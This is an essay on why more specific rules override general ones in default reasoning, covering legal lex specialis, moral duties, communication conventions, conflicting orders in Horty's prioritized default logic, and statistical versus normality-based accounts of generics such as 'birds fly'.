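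## Whether the justification extends beyond statistics

The doctor prefers 0.9 to 0.6 because every patient with the marker is one of the thousand. The 90 per cent rate already reflects any effect that being one of the thousand has on a patient's chances, so the general rate adds no information. This is true regardless of who compiled the two rates or what they intended.

A rule about a narrower class doesn't automatically reflect a rule about the wider one. A legislature, for example, can pass a law about renting houses without considering its older law about contracts. Pollock confined specificity to statistics and a few other kinds of reasoning. He included law and duty among these on Nute's advice, but didn't explain why the specific rule prevails there. The explanation differs from one kind of rule to another.

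### A statute and its exception

Lawyers have a maxim for such conflicts, *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, meaning that special law prevails over general law. Prakken (1991) says in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law* that lawyers generally accept it as legally valid, at least in continental Europe. In one of his examples, a general rule makes contracts binding only on the people who sign them, while a special rule makes contracts for renting a house binding on later owners too. The special rule prevails, so someone who buys a house from a landlord has to honour the tenant's contract.

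When a special legal rule conflicts with a general one, judges presume that the legislature meant the special rule as an exception, since it would otherwise never have its intended effect. This reasoning doesn't depend on frequencies. Poole made the same argument about emus, but it is more convincing for laws because a legislature, unlike nature, can intend an exception. Even so, a special rule in an ordinary statute doesn't usually prevail over a general rule in a constitution, however clearly the legislature intended it to.

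Intention also matters in Prakken's example of a wall with loose bricks near a road. Loose bricks are a maintenance problem, which the landlord must deal with. Near a road they are also dangerous, and the tenant must deal with dangers. Loui's definition of specificity favours the argument that the tenant must act, because that argument starts from more of the facts. Prakken thinks the case is open. The rule about dangers covers all dangers, not only those caused by poor maintenance, so we can't assume that whoever made it meant it as an exception to the rule about maintenance.

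A statistician could not settle this by specificity either, since dangers and maintenance problems overlap and neither class contains the other. But a statistician could count how often tenants repair loose walls near roads. If they repair 90 per cent of them, this tenant will probably repair this one, but that would not establish whose duty the repair is.

Suppose the road is seldom used and, under another rule, loose bricks beside such a road are not dangerous. The argument about the tenant then fails at an earlier step, and the landlord must act. Prakken therefore requires an argument to win at every step, whereas Poole's definition compared only the final conclusions.

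Legal rules also differ from statistics in that they support inferences in only one direction. Someone who kills is guilty of a crime, but someone who kills in self-defence is not. If these were ordinary if-then statements, a prosecutor could argue that Bob is guilty because he killed a man, and that he therefore did not act in self-defence, since people who kill in self-defence are not guilty. Prakken points out that lawyers do not argue like this, and he blocks the argument by treating legal rules as Reiter defaults, which allow reasoning only from conditions to conclusions. Frequencies can support inferences in both directions. If courts rarely convict people who killed in self-defence, a conviction is some evidence that the killer did not act in self-defence.

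Even the wording of a legal rule can affect the result. A sale obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, but the seller need not deliver to a buyer who refuses to pay. In Prakken's system, that buyer must still pay if separate rules impose the two obligations. If a single rule imposes both, the exception defeats the whole rule and nothing follows about payment. He thinks lawyers have to decide whether the obligations are connected, because logic can't decide it.

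### A duty and its exception

Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, hopes that a single account of default reasoning can cover moral rules as well as factual generalizations such as "birds fly". His example is that one should not speed, but may do so to avoid an accident. On his proposal, we may draw a conclusion by default if we know a reason for it and every reason we know against it is more general. Being on the road gives a driver a reason not to speed, but the fact that speeding would prevent an accident is a more specific reason to allow it, so the driver may speed.

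The answer is right because preventing a crash matters more than keeping to the speed limit, not because the exception is narrow. "One may speed when late for an appointment" is equally narrow, but we reject it because being punctual does not matter more than keeping to the limit. Delgrande agrees that being late should make no difference.

Once someone has accepted the exception for accidents, it prevails over the general duty much as 0.9 prevails over 0.6. The exception is a verdict about what to do after weighing everything, so it already takes account of the reasons against speeding. But many specific duties are what the philosopher David Ross called prima facie duties, which give a person a reason to act that other reasons may outweigh. Suppose a friend asks whether you like the present she gave you, and you don't. You have a general duty not to lie and a more specific duty to spare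 a friend's feelings about a present. People who disagree about what to do here argue about the importance of honesty and kindness. They couldn't settle the disagreement by pointing out that the duty to be kind about presents covers fewer situations.

Counting cases would not help either. Particularism is the view that morality does not depend on general principles, and some of its defenders allow that certain facts, such as having made a promise, are reasons by default. *Particularism and Default Reasons* argues that such defaults matter to the dispute about principles only if they have no precise implications about how often they fail. If so, there could be a default reason to keep promises however many broken promises were justified.

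### A flight that is not in the timetable

Travellers conclude that there is no flight at three o'clock if an airline's timetable doesn't list one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a convention of communication. A similar convention leads readers of a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe to assume that there is no bridge. The assumption would be reasonable even if most rivers had bridges, because the puzzle's author would have mentioned one.

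Suppose the airline adds a footnote saying that the timetable leaves out charter flights. A traveller can then no longer infer from the timetable that there is no charter flight at three. The footnote is more specific than the general convention, but it prevails because the airline wrote it and can suspend its own convention. If a passenger had written the same words in the margin, they would be only one stranger's testimony.

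Frequencies matter when a traveller asks how far to trust the timetable. If flights leave at 1 per cent of unlisted times over the whole year but at 20 per cent of them in the week before Christmas, someone travelling that week should use the 20 per cent figure, for the same reason as the doctor. The traveller therefore relies on the airline's announcement to interpret a blank space in the timetable and on the narrower statistic to judge how likely that blank is to be wrong.

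### An object that looks red

Things that look red usually are red, but a white object also looks red under a red light. Someone who knows that the light is red should stop judging the object's color by how it looks. The principle of specificity does not strictly apply here, because the red light is only an undercutting defeater. It removes the reason to think the object is red without giving a reason to think it is not, so no two rules conflict.

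The justification for preferring narrower frequencies also applies to judging an object's colour by how it looks. Suppose half the parts on a conveyor belt are red and half are white, and that in white light 99 per cent of those that look red are red. Under red light all the parts look red, so only half of those that look red are red. An inspector who knows about the light should use the rate for parts that look red under red light, which is 50 per cent and favours neither colour. This is another example of Pollock's subproperty defeater. The inspector doesn't need to have counted any parts, because knowing how red light affects white surfaces is enough to estimate what a count would show.

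### Two orders

A colonel orders all vehicles to stay on the base tonight, and a captain orders a driver to take the ambulance into town. The captain's order is more specific, but the driver should obey the colonel, who has the higher rank. If the colonel had given both orders, the driver should take the ambulance, because she presumably meant the specific order as an exception to the general one.

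Rank has no counterpart in statistics. If a hospital's director reports the recovery rate for all patients and a junior clerk reports the rate for patients with the marker, the doctor still needs the clerk's figure. If the clerk is careless, the doctor has a reason to doubt the figure, but she still needs to know the rate for patients with the marker.

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, lists specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning as sources of priority between defaults. His logic adds a ranking of defaults by strength to Reiter's. When the conditions of two defaults hold and their conclusions conflict, the stronger default defeats the weaker one. For Tweety the penguin, the default that penguins don't fly defeats the default that birds fly. The logic works the same way whatever the source of the priority.

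Horty also lets people reason about the priorities, by allowing a default to have the conclusion that one default is stronger than another. He illustrates this with Nixon, but the same structure fits the ambulance:

1. The colonel ordered the ambulance to stay, so it should stay.
2. The captain ordered it to go, so it should go.
3. The colonel outranks the captain, so default 1 is stronger than default 2.
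4. The captain's order is more specific, so default 2 is stronger than default 1.
5. Rank matters more than specificity in an army, so default 3 is stronger than default 4.

Default 5 gives default 3 priority over default 4, so default 1 is stronger than default 2 and the ambulance stays. Without default 5, two sets of conclusions would be acceptable, one in which rank prevails and the ambulance stays, and one in which specificity prevails and it goes.

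Other researchers have also come to see specificity as one of several bases for priority. Prakken later described it as one way of comparing arguments. *Specificity and context dependent preferences in argumentation systems* (2022) treats it as a special case of context-dependent preferences, not essentially different from the rest.

Whether one reason takes priority over another because of authority or because of reliability can change the right answer, even when the order of strength stays the same. In one of Horty's examples, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The soldier should do what the captain ordered, because the colonel's order doesn't reduce the captain's authority. In another, a mathematician reports a proof of a conjecture, and a more reliable mathematician reports a proof that the conjecture is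 false. A third, more reliable than either, warns that the second is too unreliable to trust. Here we should not fall back on the first mathematician, because if the second is too unreliable to trust, the less reliable first is too.

These examples led Horty to change his account of undercutting. He had treated it as lowering a default's priority below some threshold, which would have excluded the captain's order along with the major's. He now uses separate defaults to exclude particular ones. If someone has taken a drug that makes everything look red, for example, one such default excludes the inference from looking red to being red. If they have also taken an antidote, a second default excludes the first, and they can make the inference again.

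Horty's logic describes all these conflicts well, but it doesn't justify the preference for specific rules. Someone has to supply the priorities, or the defaults from which they follow. If no priority favours the rule about penguins over the rule about birds, the logic leaves the conflict about Tweety unresolved, as it does the one about Nixon.

### Whether "birds fly" is a statistic

Legislatures, airlines and colonels can explain which exceptions they meant to make to the rules they issue. Nobody issued the generalization "birds fly", so something other than an issuer's intentions must explain why it overrides "animals do not fly" and is overridden by "penguins do not fly".

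Kyburg and Teng, in *Evaluating Defaults*, think the justification comes from frequencies. They complain that researchers adjust defaults until they get the conclusions they want, which makes the defaults useless for finding out what to conclude. They propose instead a standard of validity based on an agreed tolerance for error, such as 10 per cent. A default is valid if, whenever someone's evidence allows them to use it, its conclusion is false in at most that proportion of the relevant possibilities that fit what they know.

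This standard yields the exceptions that Reiter and Criscuolo added by hand. Someone who knows that nearly all birds fly and nearly all penguins do not must restrict the first default to birds not known to be penguins, because otherwise it would lead to error almost every time they met a penguin. For the same reason, the default that animals do not fly must exclude anything known to be a bird. Both conflicts have the same logical form, with one rule for flying and one against, so we can't tell from the form alone which rule to apply, but we can if we also know which class contains the other and how common flying is in each.

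Kyburg and Teng apply their interval rule to defaults too. If between 90 and 98 per cent of birds fly, and between 50 and 100 per cent of red birds do, the default about birds still covers red ones. If the upper limit for red birds were 95 per cent, the default would no longer cover them, and no default about red birds would replace it, because perhaps only half of them fly. If defaults work like this, specificity needs no justification beyond the statistical one. This account also has the sudden jumps that Wallmann criticized, and it does not help with statutes or orders.

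In *More Truths about Generic Truth*, Asher and Pelletier (2012) deny that sentences like "birds fly" report frequencies. "Turtles live to be 100" can be true even though most turtles die within a few hours of hatching, because it can describe how a turtle's life goes when nothing goes wrong. They accept that "normal" sometimes has a statistical sense, in which the sentence is false, and they think context usually shows which sense a speaker intends.

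Asher and Pelletier also criticize the linguist Ariel Cohen's proposal that a generic sentence is true, roughly, when the probability is above one half. On this proposal, a coin that landed heads 50.000000001 per cent of the time would normally land heads, which seems wrong. Kyburg and Teng can avoid this objection by choosing a small tolerance for error. "This machine crushes oranges" is harder for them, because it could be true of a machine that nobody has ever switched on. "Ducks lay eggs" is difficult for both sides, because it is true even though male ducks do not lay eggs and are not abnormal for that reason. Asher and Pelletier admit that such examples are a problem for their account.

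Anyone who rejects frequencies must also explain how people could learn defaults. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, holds that defaults are not probabilities, even very high ones. He concedes that we have a good model of how people learn probabilities and no comparable model for defaults, because nobody has explained how evidence against a default differs from a mere exception to it. Each flightless bird lowers the proportion of birds that fly, but if "birds fly" could be true when no living bird flew, it is unclear what observation would count against it.

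The account based on normality does offer a reason for specificity similar to the statistical one. On Asher and Pelletier's view, "penguins don't fly" is true if every individual, such as Opus, is flightless in the possible situations where he is a normal penguin, and "birds fly" is true if every individual flies in the situations where he is a normal bird. Both can be true because Opus is never a normal bird and a normal penguin in the same situation. To draw a conclusion about the real Opus, who is a penguin, we have to choose which situations to go by. A normal penguin is always a bird, so the situations where Opus is a normal penguin take account of both facts. The situations where he is a normal bird need not take account of his being a penguin. *A Formalism for Nonmonotonic Reasoning Encoded Generics* proves the specificity rule as a theorem of a logic for such sentences, so it doesn't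 need to add the rule as a separate priority.

This reason lacks the connection with accuracy that supports the doctor's 0.9. Suppose that turtles live to be 100, but turtles of one species live to be 150, and Tim is a new hatchling of that species. The specific default takes precedence over the general one, and it may well better describe the kind of animal Tim is. But Tim will probably be dead by the evening, and someone betting on how long he will live should ignore both defaults and find out how many hatchlings of his species survive.
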